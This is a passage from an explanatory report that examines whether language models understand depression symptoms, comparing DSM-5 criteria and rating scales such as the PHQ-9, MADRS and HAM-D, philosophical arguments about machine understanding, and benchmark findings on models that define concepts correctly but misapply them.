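# Do Language Models Understand the Symptoms of Depression? Testing Them Against Clinical Rating Criteria

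## Depressive symptoms and the scales that rate them

Major depression is a mental disorder that clinicians diagnose from what a person reports about mood, sleep, appetite and thinking, and from what other people can see. No blood test or scan can confirm the diagnosis, so psychiatry relies on written rating criteria, which turn a symptom into a yes-or-no judgement or a number. Researchers have used the same criteria to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer written instructions, known as prompts. Researchers have had such models recite the criteria, pick out symptoms in people's writing, score clinical interviews and fill in depression questionnaires. The value of a good result on any of these tests depends partly on the criteria, which are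 less uniform than a newcomer might expect.

### The diagnostic criteria

The usual definition comes from DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), a report from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, lists the nine symptoms of a major depressive episode. In short form they are:

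1. depressed mood, which the person reports or others observe
2. loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities (anhedonia)
3. a significant change in weight or appetite, in either direction
4. insomnia, or hypersomnia (sleeping too much)
5. agitation or slowing of movement that other people can observe
6. fatigue or low energy
7. a sense of worthlessness, or excessive guilt
8. impaired ability to think, concentrate or make decisions
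9. recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts, or a suicide attempt

A diagnosis requires at least five of the nine symptoms, one of which must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must occur in the same two weeks and mark a change from how the person was before. Most of them must last most of the day, nearly every day, though weight change and thoughts of death need not. Together they must cause clinically significant distress or impairment in work, social life or another important area. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a medical illness or a history of mania.

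UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), which reproduces the manual's revised text, lists "hopeless" with "sad" and "empty" as an example of depressed mood rather than as a separate symptom.

### Items, anchors and bands

A rating scale measures how severe depression is, whereas the manual gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. Each item on the scale covers a question or a symptom. The patient or a clinician gives every item a number, and these numbers add up to the total score. Ranges of the total score, called severity bands, have labels such as "mild" or "severe". Seven scales appear repeatedly in the research on language models.

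| Scale | Who fills it in | Items | Range | Severity bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Patient | 9 | 0–27 | Minimal from 0, mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20 |
| PHQ-8 (the same without the item on death and self-harm) | Patient | 8 | 0–24 | As above |
| BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory) | Patient | 21 | 0–63 | Minimal 0–13, mild 14–19, moderate 20–28, severe 29–63 |
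| SDS (Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale) | Patient | 20 | 20–80, often converted to 25–100 | Converted score: normal below 50, mild 50–59, moderate 60–69, severe 70 and above |
| GDS-15 (Geriatric Depression Scale, for older adults) | Patient | 15, yes or no | 0–15 | Normal 0–4, mild 5–8, moderate 9–11, severe 12–15 |
| HAM-D (Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression) | Clinician | 17 | 0–52 | Cut-offs vary; one common set is normal 0–7, mild 8–16, moderate 17–23, severe 24 and above |
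| MADRS (Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale) | Clinician | 10 | 0–60 | Absent 0–6, mild 7–19, moderate 20–34, severe 35–60 |

An anchor is the description attached to a score on an item. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) presents a scale built directly on the nine DSM symptoms. Every item has the same four anchors, which are frequencies over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) and nearly every day (3). MADRS anchors describe the symptom itself. For the item "reported sadness", a 2 means the patient is low but brightens up without difficulty, a 4 means pervasive gloom that outside events can still influence, and a 6 means continuous, unvarying misery. The odd scores have no description and stand for the steps between.

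The scales also classify hopelessness differently. The second PHQ-9 item is "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless", which follows the DSM, and the HAM-D likewise includes pessimism about the future under depressed mood. The BDI-II has a separate item for pessimism. The MADRS includes the feeling of being without hope in its definition of reported sadness, but also has a separate item for pessimistic thoughts. Kroenke and colleagues name hopelessness as an example of a symptom outside the DSM-IV criteria, although the word appears in their own questionnaire, the PHQ-9. So if a language model lists hopelessness as a separate symptom, a grader using DSM-5 could mark an error where a grader using the BDI-II would not.

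### One complaint, three scores

Suppose a patient tells a clinician, "I go to bed at eleven and fall asleep right away, but most nights for the past two weeks I've woken at one and lain awake until three."

The PHQ-9 scores a symptom only by the number of days it occurs. "Most nights" is more than half the days, so the sleep item scores 2 out of 3. The MADRS item "reduced sleep" rates the amount of sleep lost, and a 4 out of 6 means sleep "reduced or broken by at least two hours". The HAM-D divides insomnia by the time of night into three items, each scored from 0 to 2. This patient scores 0 for falling asleep, which is no trouble, and 2 for waking during the night.

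The third HAM-D item, late insomnia, is less clear. The University of Iowa's copy of the scale gives 1 point for waking in the early hours and going back to sleep, and a rater might count waking at 1 a.m. Some scoring guides limit late insomnia to trouble that starts at least five hours after bedtime. Under that rule the item scores 0, and the three items total 2 out of 6.

Small changes to the complaint move the scores in different directions:

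| Complaint | PHQ-9 sleep item (0–3) | MADRS reduced sleep (0–6) | HAM-D insomnia items (0–6 together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake for two hours in the middle of most nights | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Awake for half an hour in the middle of every night | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleeps twelve hours every night | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The PHQ-9 sleep item includes sleeping too much, which the other two scales do not score. Even a rater who understands sleep well therefore needs to know which scale is in use to give the right score. A rater who has memorized the anchors could give that score with little idea of what a bad night is like.

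### Different patients, different scales

Two people can both satisfy the five-of-nine rule for depression and have no symptom in common. One patient might have depressed mood, insomnia, weight loss, agitation and a sense of worthlessness, while another has loss of interest, hypersomnia, weight gain, slowing and guilt.

Fried and Nesse, in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), found 1,030 distinct symptom profiles among 3,703 depressed outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large American treatment trial. The most common profile occurred in only 1.8% of the patients, and 501 profiles occurred in just one patient each. Controlling for overall severity did not reduce the variety.

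Later work makes symptom combinations look more orderly. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* that how often each combination occurs matters as well as how many there are. *The many faces of mental disorders*, the National Elf Service's commentary on that study, reports that for depression, the ten most common combinations covered 55.4% of the 46,259 people who had filled in the PHQ-9, while 201 of the 222 combinations each covered less than 1%. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* similarly found that eight profiles accounted for 55.6% of people who scored 10 or more, and that a quarter of them reported all nine symptoms.

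The two findings disagree partly because they count symptoms differently. Nine yes-or-no symptoms allow only 512 patterns, of which 227 meet the five-of-nine rule, so a count of 1,030 is possible only if one splits the symptoms more finely, for instance by separating insomnia from hypersomnia, which the PHQ-9 merges. Both findings can therefore be true, and both suggest that a language model that has learned the textbook case could do well on average but still misjudge the large minority of patients who do not fit it.

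The scales differ in which symptoms they cover. Fried's *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2016) compared seven of them, including the BDI-II, SDS, HAM-D and MADRS, and found 52 different symptoms. Fried measured the overlap between two scales as the number of symptoms they share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical content. The average overlap was 0.36. About 40% of the symptoms appeared on only one scale, and 12% appeared on all seven.

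Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to sort the items into symptoms. They found an overlap of 0.574. Their 23 categories were coarser, which probably explains much of the rise.

These differences affect total scores. Fried and Nesse, in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, point out that scales place the same patients in different severity groups and that their totals often correlate only moderately. Scores also depend on who does the rating. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales*, a study of 1,014 inpatients, concluded that self-ratings and clinician ratings complement each other. A language model that matches a patient's BDI-II total therefore won't necessarily match a clinician's HAM-D total.

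### How well people agree

Studies of raters, human or machine, report a handful of statistics.

- Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.
- Intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people rated, and in its stricter form it drops when one rater consistently scores higher than another.
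- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance, in points, between a predicted score and the reference score.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
- AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so that 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.
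- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

None of these measures is enough on its own. If one rater always scores five points above another, their correlation is 1 but their mean absolute error is 5. Base rates can also make a result look better than it is. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen 3.5 27B to estimate PHQ-9 totals from people's chats with a mental health app. At the usual cut-off of 10, it reached a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. But about 80% of the test users were above the cut-off, so a rule that flagged everybody would have had a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of about 80%.

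Human agreement is high in some settings and poor in others. In a study by Kroenke and colleagues, mental health professionals asked patients the PHQ-9 questions by telephone within 48 hours of the patients' filling in the form. The two totals correlated at 0.84 and had almost identical averages. Agreement is easier to reach in this case because the same person answers the same nine questions both times. Agreement between clinicians' ratings depends heavily on training. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 541 psychiatric interviews whose raters had first had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on every MADRS item. Only one person rated each interview, though, so it is unknown how much a second clinician's ratings would have differed. Fried and Nesse describe agreement between raters on the HAM-D as poor.

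*Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* notes that the DSM-5 field trials, in which different clinicians assessed the same patients, found "questionable" reliability for the diagnosis of depression. A model that disagrees with a clinician's diagnosis may therefore be making the kind of error a second clinician would make.

Reliability, the agreement between ratings, also differs from validity, which is how well a score measures depression. In the original PHQ-9 study, a total of 10 or more had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% against a professional's interview. A pooled analysis of 44,503 people, cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, put both at 85%. Even with this accuracy, only 36 of the 103 patients in the original interview sample who scored 10 or more had major depression, because the condition was uncommon in that group. The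 scoring rule also made a large difference. When Kroenke and colleagues diagnosed depression by counting symptoms, sensitivity rose from 37% to 73% if they counted symptoms present on more than half the days instead of only those present nearly every day. Many studies of language models treat a questionnaire total as the truth to predict, but these results are a reason to treat it as approximate.

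### Putting the scales to a model

To have a language model answer a scale, researchers put the items and the permitted answers in a prompt and record the model's choices, sometimes after telling it to answer as a depressed person would. To have it rate someone else, they supply the person's words and the rating criteria. The prompt can give the model a lot of help. For example, Kebe and colleagues' prompt for a single MADRS item contains the relevant part of the interview, the definition of the item, the anchors from 0 to 6, and seven worked examples, one for each score. The model has to predict the rating that the practitioner "would likely give" and return it with a short explanation and the lines of the interview that support it.

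## What it would mean for a model to understand a symptom

A language model that returns the score the rating criteria prescribe under Kebe and colleagues' MADRS prompt has matched the criteria, but this doesn't show how it chose the score. The prompt includes seven worked examples, and the model might simply have copied the score from the one whose wording was closest to the patient's. It is harder to say whether the model understands the symptom, partly because people use "understand" for several abilities. A person usually has all of them, but a model might have only some.

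### Six abilities

The simplest kind of understanding is being able to *state the criterion*. If someone asks what DSM-5 means by loss of interest, a model should give the manual's full definition. An answer that left out the two-week duration would be incomplete, and so would one that defined the sleep symptom as insomnia alone.

*Recognising the symptom* in ordinary words is harder, because patients seldom use the manual's vocabulary. Someone might say, "I still go to band practice on Thursdays, but I could be waiting for a bus." This describes lost pleasure without naming it. A model that flags "I don't enjoy anything any more" but misses the remark about band practice is probably reacting to vocabulary.

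*Grading* a symptom means identifying the detail that determines its score on a given scale. On the PHQ-9, losing interest on three days out of fourteen scores 1 and losing it on twelve scores 3, however dramatically the person describes it. A model fails if its score stays the same when three days become twelve, or rises when only the wording becomes more anguished. The MADRS anchors describe intensity, so on that scale the model would have to respond to the anguish it ignored on the PHQ-9.

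A person who lies awake for two hours most nights will probably be tired by day and may find it hard to concentrate. A model with *knowledge of what tends to go with the symptom* would give fatigue a higher probability after reading about broken sleep than after reading about guilt. If every symptom raised the model's estimate of every other by the same amount, the model would have learned only that depressed people tend to have many symptoms.

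*Withholding the symptom* means not marking it as present when something else explains the person's words. The mother of a newborn may say that she is up at three every night, but if she falls asleep as soon as the baby does, she has broken sleep, not insomnia. A runner who hasn't run for two months because of a broken ankle, and misses it badly, has not lost interest in running. A model that marks both symptoms as present has failed, even if it correctly identifies every true case.

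The last ability is *answering as someone who has the symptom*, which researchers tested in a 2023 role-play experiment. A model playing a person with anhedonia should not report little interest in anything and then describe its holiday plans with delight. Simulated patients also should not all choose the highest answer to every item, since real patients vary.

A language model's good result on one of the six abilities is weak evidence about the other five. In people, these abilities tend to come together. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that when a person can explain something, we reasonably presume that they can also diagnose it and predict what it will do. They argue that this presumption is unsafe for language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. Researchers have already found models that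 define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

### From matching to understanding

The usual reasoning from good test results to understanding has three premises:

1. The criteria say what the symptoms are.
2. The model's outputs match the criteria over many cases.
3. Only a grasp of the symptoms would produce that match.

Therefore the model understands the symptoms.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion is hard to reject. Experiments can provide evidence about premises 2 and 3, because premise 2 is about test results and premise 3 is about what produces them. Premise 1 is a claim about depression, and it would be open to dispute even if language models did not exist.

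### A symptom is more than its item

The patient who lay awake from one until three scored differently on each scale for the same nights, so no single scoring rule can fully define the symptom.

Matthew Ratcliffe, a philosopher who works in phenomenology (the study of the structure of experience) and has drawn on questionnaire answers from people with depression, has a deeper objection. In *The interpersonal structure of depression*, Ratcliffe (2018) observes that the DSM-5 criteria do not explicitly mention relations with other people, although guilt and worthlessness at least point towards them. Yet almost every detailed first-person account describes a painful disconnection from others, and Ratcliffe holds that the other symptoms make little sense apart from it. On that view, the musician who could be waiting for a bus may have lost the sense that the rest of the band are company, and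 a scale that rates interest by itself captures only part of a larger change.

One item can also cover quite different experiences. Ratcliffe distinguishes losing hope in a particular project, which leaves a person able to hope for other things, from losing the capacity to hope at all. People in either state could tick "nearly every day" on the PHQ-9 item about feeling down, depressed or hopeless. According to a review of Ratcliffe's *Experiences of Depression* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, many different changes in a person's sense of the world satisfy the diagnostic criteria. A loss that leaves that sense intact can also satisfy them.

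A defender of premise 1 can make a weaker claim, that the criteria specify which reports clinicians will count as the symptom, and that a shared scale can hardly do more. This is hard to dispute, but it supports only the conclusion that the model knows how to apply the criteria. That may be enough for a second rater in a drug trial but too little for a therapist.

There is also no agreed richer standard to replace the criteria. The philosopher Anthony Vincent Fernandez argues that some depression is better described as an erosion of the degree to which moods situate a person in the world at all than as a special kind of mood or feeling. Fernandez thinks this account differs fundamentally from Ratcliffe's, though a person could fit both. Anyone who wanted to test a model against the experience of depression would first have to choose between such accounts or decide to test against several.

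### Which cases the model has matched

The "many cases" might be ten thousand posts from a depression forum, nearly all by people who are depressed and say so. A model could match the raters on almost every post without being tested on the bus remark, the newborn or the broken ankle.

A model can do well on what looks like a test of reasoning without reasoning. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which the model reads a short argument, such as a case for letting felons vote, and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Other researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. Current models are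 far stronger than BERT, so its results don't predict how they would score.

A depression test could contain clues of this sort if, for instance, depressed participants mentioned medication more often or gave longer answers. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling patient. A model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor could instead look up how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which the doctor is still trying to find. Someone who sleeps badly while taking steroids can give the same answers on a sleep item as a depressed insomniac, but the cause is different, and the diagnosis depends on the cause.

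One remedy is to test the model on pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. Researchers may learn more about a model from fifty such pairs than from ten thousand forum posts. They could change "most nights" to "two nights" in a complaint, or mention that the patient has a newborn, and check whether the score changes when it should, and only then.

Mitchell and Krakauer raise the broader worry that, at the scale of modern models, any test might contain statistical patterns complex enough to allow near-perfect performance without humanlike understanding. This is possible, but if every test is suspect however researchers build it, no result could count as evidence for or against a model's understanding. The worry is more useful as a reason to look for specific patterns that would let a model do well on a particular test without understanding.

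### Other ways to produce a match

Under Premise 3, only a grasp of the symptoms can explain a match. Several other explanations are worth considering, and some could explain more than others.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it has memorised an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Such a table is easy to build for a questionnaire like the PHQ-9, which has nine items with four possible answers each and can therefore be filled in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways. A table with a row for each would always give the right total and severity band, but nobody would say it knows what sadness is.

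A patient speaking freely could form 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word complaints from a vocabulary of a thousand words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10³⁶ would remain, far more than any computer could store. A stored table of complaints and their scores therefore cannot explain a model's success with complaints it has never seen. The model could still succeed by learning which words tend to accompany which scores and combining these associations into an estimate.

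Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the view that language models are flexible relatives of Block's machine. They agree that models memorise fragments of their training text and exploit shallow correlations, but argue that the same models also form more general internal structures. The useful question, they argue, is which of these a model relies on for a given task.

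A more specific worry is that a model has memorised the scales. The PHQ-9 and its scoring rules are easy to find online, so they are very probably in a model's training data. Memorisation could explain a model reciting the criteria perfectly and correctly scoring answers that use the form's wording, but it could not explain a model correctly applying a sleep item invented for the test, with anchors that appear on no published scale.

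#### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 objection is instead that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English book of instructions for handling them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the instructions he sends back correct answers without understanding a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either. The story is easy to rewrite so that patients' complaints go in and correct MADRS scores come out.

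If the argument works, it applies to every program, however well it performs, so no test of depression symptoms could weaken it. The debate has been about whether it works, and three replies matter most here.

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man understands nothing but argue that the whole system of man, instructions and symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, do every step in his head and leave the room, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Critics respond that running the program might create an understander separate from the man, in which case his ignorance is irrelevant.

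Proponents of the robot reply argue that symbols would acquire meaning if the computer had cameras and limbs and could see and touch a hamburger. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room, which the man would process with no more understanding than before.

The other-minds reply is the closest to clinical practice. The argument is that we can tell whether other people understand only by how they behave, so we should apply the same standard to a computer. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do, and that a program can produce its output without understanding.

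#### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model trained only on the form of language, its strings of words, has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and one day cuts in and impersonates one of them. It does well at small talk, but as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) retells the story, when an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot understand them because it has never come across a coconut or a catapult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this to an older comparison by Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

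Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect a difference in behaviour, because the octopus should fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument is therefore easier to check, and it is weakened when models handle situations that appear nowhere in their training text. One reply is that the octopus could learn more than they allow, because the relations among words might mirror the relations among things closely enough for a system to recover the structure of the world from text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines this proposal. Many current models also train on images as well as text, so the octopus, which has only a cable, no longer represents them exactly.

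The octopus argument is stronger for some symptoms than for others. Clinicians can see slowed movement, while a system that knows it only from written descriptions is in roughly the octopus's position. Clinicians learn about loss of interest and guilt mostly from what patients say, and a language model gets the same kind of material. But clinicians have also enjoyed things and felt guilty themselves, a difference discussed below.

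### Clinicians sit the same kind of exam

Defenders of the argument can point out that human trainees are also judged only by their performance. Psychiatrists qualify by answering questions and assessing patients, and Kebe and colleagues' raters had to pass an agreement check. If passing shows that a trainee understands the symptoms, it seems unfair not to conclude the same about a model that passes.

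This argument is partly right, and it answers any objection that would also rule out human raters. But the same exam can be more informative about some candidates than others. Mitchell and Krakauer note that psychologists treat tests of reasoning as reliable proxies for a more general ability because of what they assume about human minds. A trainee who can grade sleep complaints has also slept badly at some point, and can't have read hundreds of thousands of patients' posts. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, write that even with human candidates, it is a standing challenge to design exams that can't be passed by rote learning. They say that examiners probe with hard cases, with counterfactual questions, and by asking for the principle behind an answer.

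A second reply concedes that "only" in premise 3 is too strong, and claims that varied tests can still make a grasp of the symptoms the best explanation. The reasoning can be put as a formula:

odds of grasp after the test = odds before the test × (chance of passing with a grasp ÷ chance of passing with a shortcut)

Suppose a model that understands a symptom would pass a test on forum posts 95% of the time, and a model that relies on vocabulary would pass 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model understands the symptom by only about 1.06. If the test instead uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact, the pass rates might be 90% and 30%, and a pass would triple the odds. Passing three such tests would multiply them by 27, provided that a shortcut that works on one test doesn't help with the others. These figures are invented, but they show why the choice of test can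 matter more than the number of cases. For each rival explanation of a pass, the table gives a test that separates it from real understanding.

| Rival explanation | What it could get right | A test on which it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the published scales | Definitions, and scores for answers worded like the form | Scoring with a newly invented item and new anchors |
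| It responds to words common in depressed people's writing | Plain complaints such as "I can't sleep" | The bus remark; the mother of a newborn |
| It judges overall severity and gives every item a similar score | Total scores and severity bands | A patient with severe insomnia whose interests are intact |
| It reproduces the textbook patient | Average answers in role-play | A patient who sleeps twelve hours and has gained weight |

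If a model failed the tests in the right-hand column, premise 3 would be doubtful for that model, whatever its average score. If it passed all four, its critics would need a rival explanation that nobody has yet described, and they might find one, as they did with BERT. The tests don't answer Searle's objection, because the man in his room would also pass all four if his instructions were good enough.

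### Whether the abilities are enough

On the ability view of understanding, which some philosophers hold, a model understands the symptoms if it has all six abilities and they hold up in unusual cases. Queloz and Beckmann cite two proponents. Robert Brandom says a student who wants to understand mathematics should practise the moves until he masters them, rather than wait for an inner light to go on, because the mastery is the understanding. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding, for people and for AI. On this view premise 3 needs little defence, because a sufficiently broad match is the same thing as a grasp of the symptoms, and the argument rests on premise 2.

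Queloz and Beckmann reject the view that understanding is just competence. They say competence concerns what someone succeeds in doing, and understanding concerns how their mind is organised. Two people with identical track records can differ in ways that will show only when they face an unfamiliar case. Competence can also rest on things other than understanding. Achilles wins his battles largely through strength and reflexes, whereas Kepler predicted the planets' motion because he had grasped its structure. Queloz and Beckmann think we keep a separate word for understanding because we can't practically observe someone's competence in every situation, but we can predict it by asking a few well-chosen questions about how things are connected.

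Mitchell and Krakauer also doubt that performance can settle whether a model understands. They describe human understanding as relying on concepts, which are mental models that include causes and let a person reason about what would happen if things were different. They leave open whether language models build anything similar, whether very large collections of statistical correlations might serve the same purpose, and whether that would be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. In a 2022 survey they cite, 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

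If understanding depends on internal organisation, researchers have to look inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding requires an internal representation that unites the many appearances of one thing, so that "lying awake", "up since three" and the same phrases in Spanish all activate it. Understanding of the state of the world requires connections between such representations, for example between broken sleep and fatigue. Principled understanding requires a general procedure in place of many memorised facts.

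Researchers look for three properties in a candidate representation of a concept. It should respond whenever the concept is present (sensitivity) and reach full strength only then (specificity), and altering it should change the model's output. Without the third property, it might be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer.

Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that the patient's symptoms activated a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that this representation activated representations of other signs of the disease. When they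 suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fit a competing diagnosis.

A model that had only learned which words occur together would not need the disease as an intermediate step. But the finding covers one prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann treat it as grounds for trusting the model only on that type of diagnosis. They add that a model can have both a sound method and several shortcuts, and that which one dominates may vary from case to case.

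An ability theorist can fairly reply that if a difference in organisation will show on some unfamiliar patient, it is a difference in ability that a wide enough set of tests would find. If it will never show on any patient, it is hard to see why a clinic should care. The two sides then disagree mainly about how a model would handle untested cases, and about whether inspecting its internals would predict this better than more testing. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer may vary by symptom.

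### Knowing what the symptom feels like

The discussion so far leaves out felt experience, which people often mean by understanding depression. Mitchell and Krakauer use the example of a tickle, a word that a language model can use correctly without ever having had the sensation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction between functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and understanding that comes from embodied experience.

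The best-known argument that knowing about an experience differs from knowing what it is like comes from a 1982 thought experiment by Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Qualia*. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Jackson took this to show that some facts are not physical, which many philosophers deny. This report relies only on the much weaker claim that a complete description of an experience may not tell you what it is like to have it. In a survey, 82% of respondents agreed that Mary in her room would not know what seeing red is like.

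In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety who could predict everything humans would say and do at a war commemoration. Feigl thought the Martian would lack the kind of empathy that depends on familiarity with the feelings. A language model that could predict every word a depressed patient would say might lack it too.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red, but gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. This brings felt understanding closer to the ability view. Critics object that a person could have the ability without the knowledge. Earl Conee's example is Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades between ones she knows. Once she is told that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she can imagine it, but she doesn't know what it looks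 like until she does. Conee argues that Mary gains acquaintance, a direct familiarity that is neither knowledge of a fact nor a skill.

Clinicians who have never been depressed diagnose depression and score interviews every day, and no one requires them to have experienced anhedonia before applying the MADRS. If they can have the first five abilities without having felt the symptom, a model's lack of the feeling cannot by itself show that it lacks those abilities. The comparison is limited because these clinicians have been sad, bored and sleepless, and can try to imagine depression from there, as Martha does with her shades of red. Whether a language model has any feelings to start from is a separate question, which its success at scoring interviews does not settle.

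Ratcliffe doubts that even a clinician can understand depression by imagining a stronger form of ordinary sadness. In a short essay, *What is it like to be depressed?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), he argues that depression changes which possibilities a person experiences at all. A tired commuter sees a cup of coffee as something to drink right now, while a depressed person may find that neither the cup nor anything else invites action. One questionnaire respondent wrote, "Every avenue I consider exploring seems shut off." A clinician who has felt bored or discouraged may therefore still have no experience of the relevant feeling. In *The phenomenology of depression and the nature of empathy* (2014), Ratcliffe adds that depression impairs the capacity for connection on which mutual empathy depends, so the sufferer too may feel that nobody can understand.

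Ratcliffe reports that people often find depression difficult or impossible to describe, and that many still do after they recover, so the text a model learns from may contain least about the strangest parts of the experience. People do use images to describe it, and one respondent compared it to "being in a bubble with no sound or colour". A model can learn that people with depression write such sentences, and can recognise or produce similar ones, whether or not it has any idea what the experience is like.

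## Knowing the diagnostic rules and applying them to cases

Language models can usually list the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. Several research groups have tested whether models that can state a rule can also apply it to cases.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work on people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

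Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the set agrees with f* everywhere. An exam made of keystones is a valid test for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. If models can also misunderstand it in other ways, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

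Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% each of the writing and editing tasks. They misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

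In another test, the researchers had a model write an example of a concept and later asked it whether that text was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied concepts about as often as the other models did, but its mistakes were consistent.

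The 32 concepts came from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and none was psychiatric. The researchers did not test people on the same tasks, and relied on examples to argue that a person who knew a concept would not fail the tasks. The study is good evidence that models of that period could define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, but it gives no failure rate for depression.

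### Facts about depression

*MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about 42 psychiatric disorders. The questions were built from PrimeKG, a public database that links diseases to drugs, genes and other things. The best models correctly identified what type of thing a term names, such as a disease or a drug, about 98% of the time. They did much worse at classifying a drug as a standard treatment for a given disorder, an off-label treatment, contraindicated (unsafe to use), or none of these. GPT-5.2 did best on this task with 58.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

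The 15 models averaged 57.1% on questions involving major depressive disorder, and the best, GPT-5 mini, scored 75.3%. They averaged 54.7% on questions involving unipolar depression, which is a separate entry in the database. Both averages include several small open models that did badly on everything.

These results provide little evidence about whether models understand symptoms, because about 77% of the facts in the benchmark link a disorder to a gene or protein. A psychiatrist who understood anhedonia well could still score poorly. The scores for single disorders also look unreliable. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on unipolar depression (67.3% to 62.2%), although GPT-4.1 scored much higher on the whole benchmark (70% to 42%).

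### Cases built from the manual

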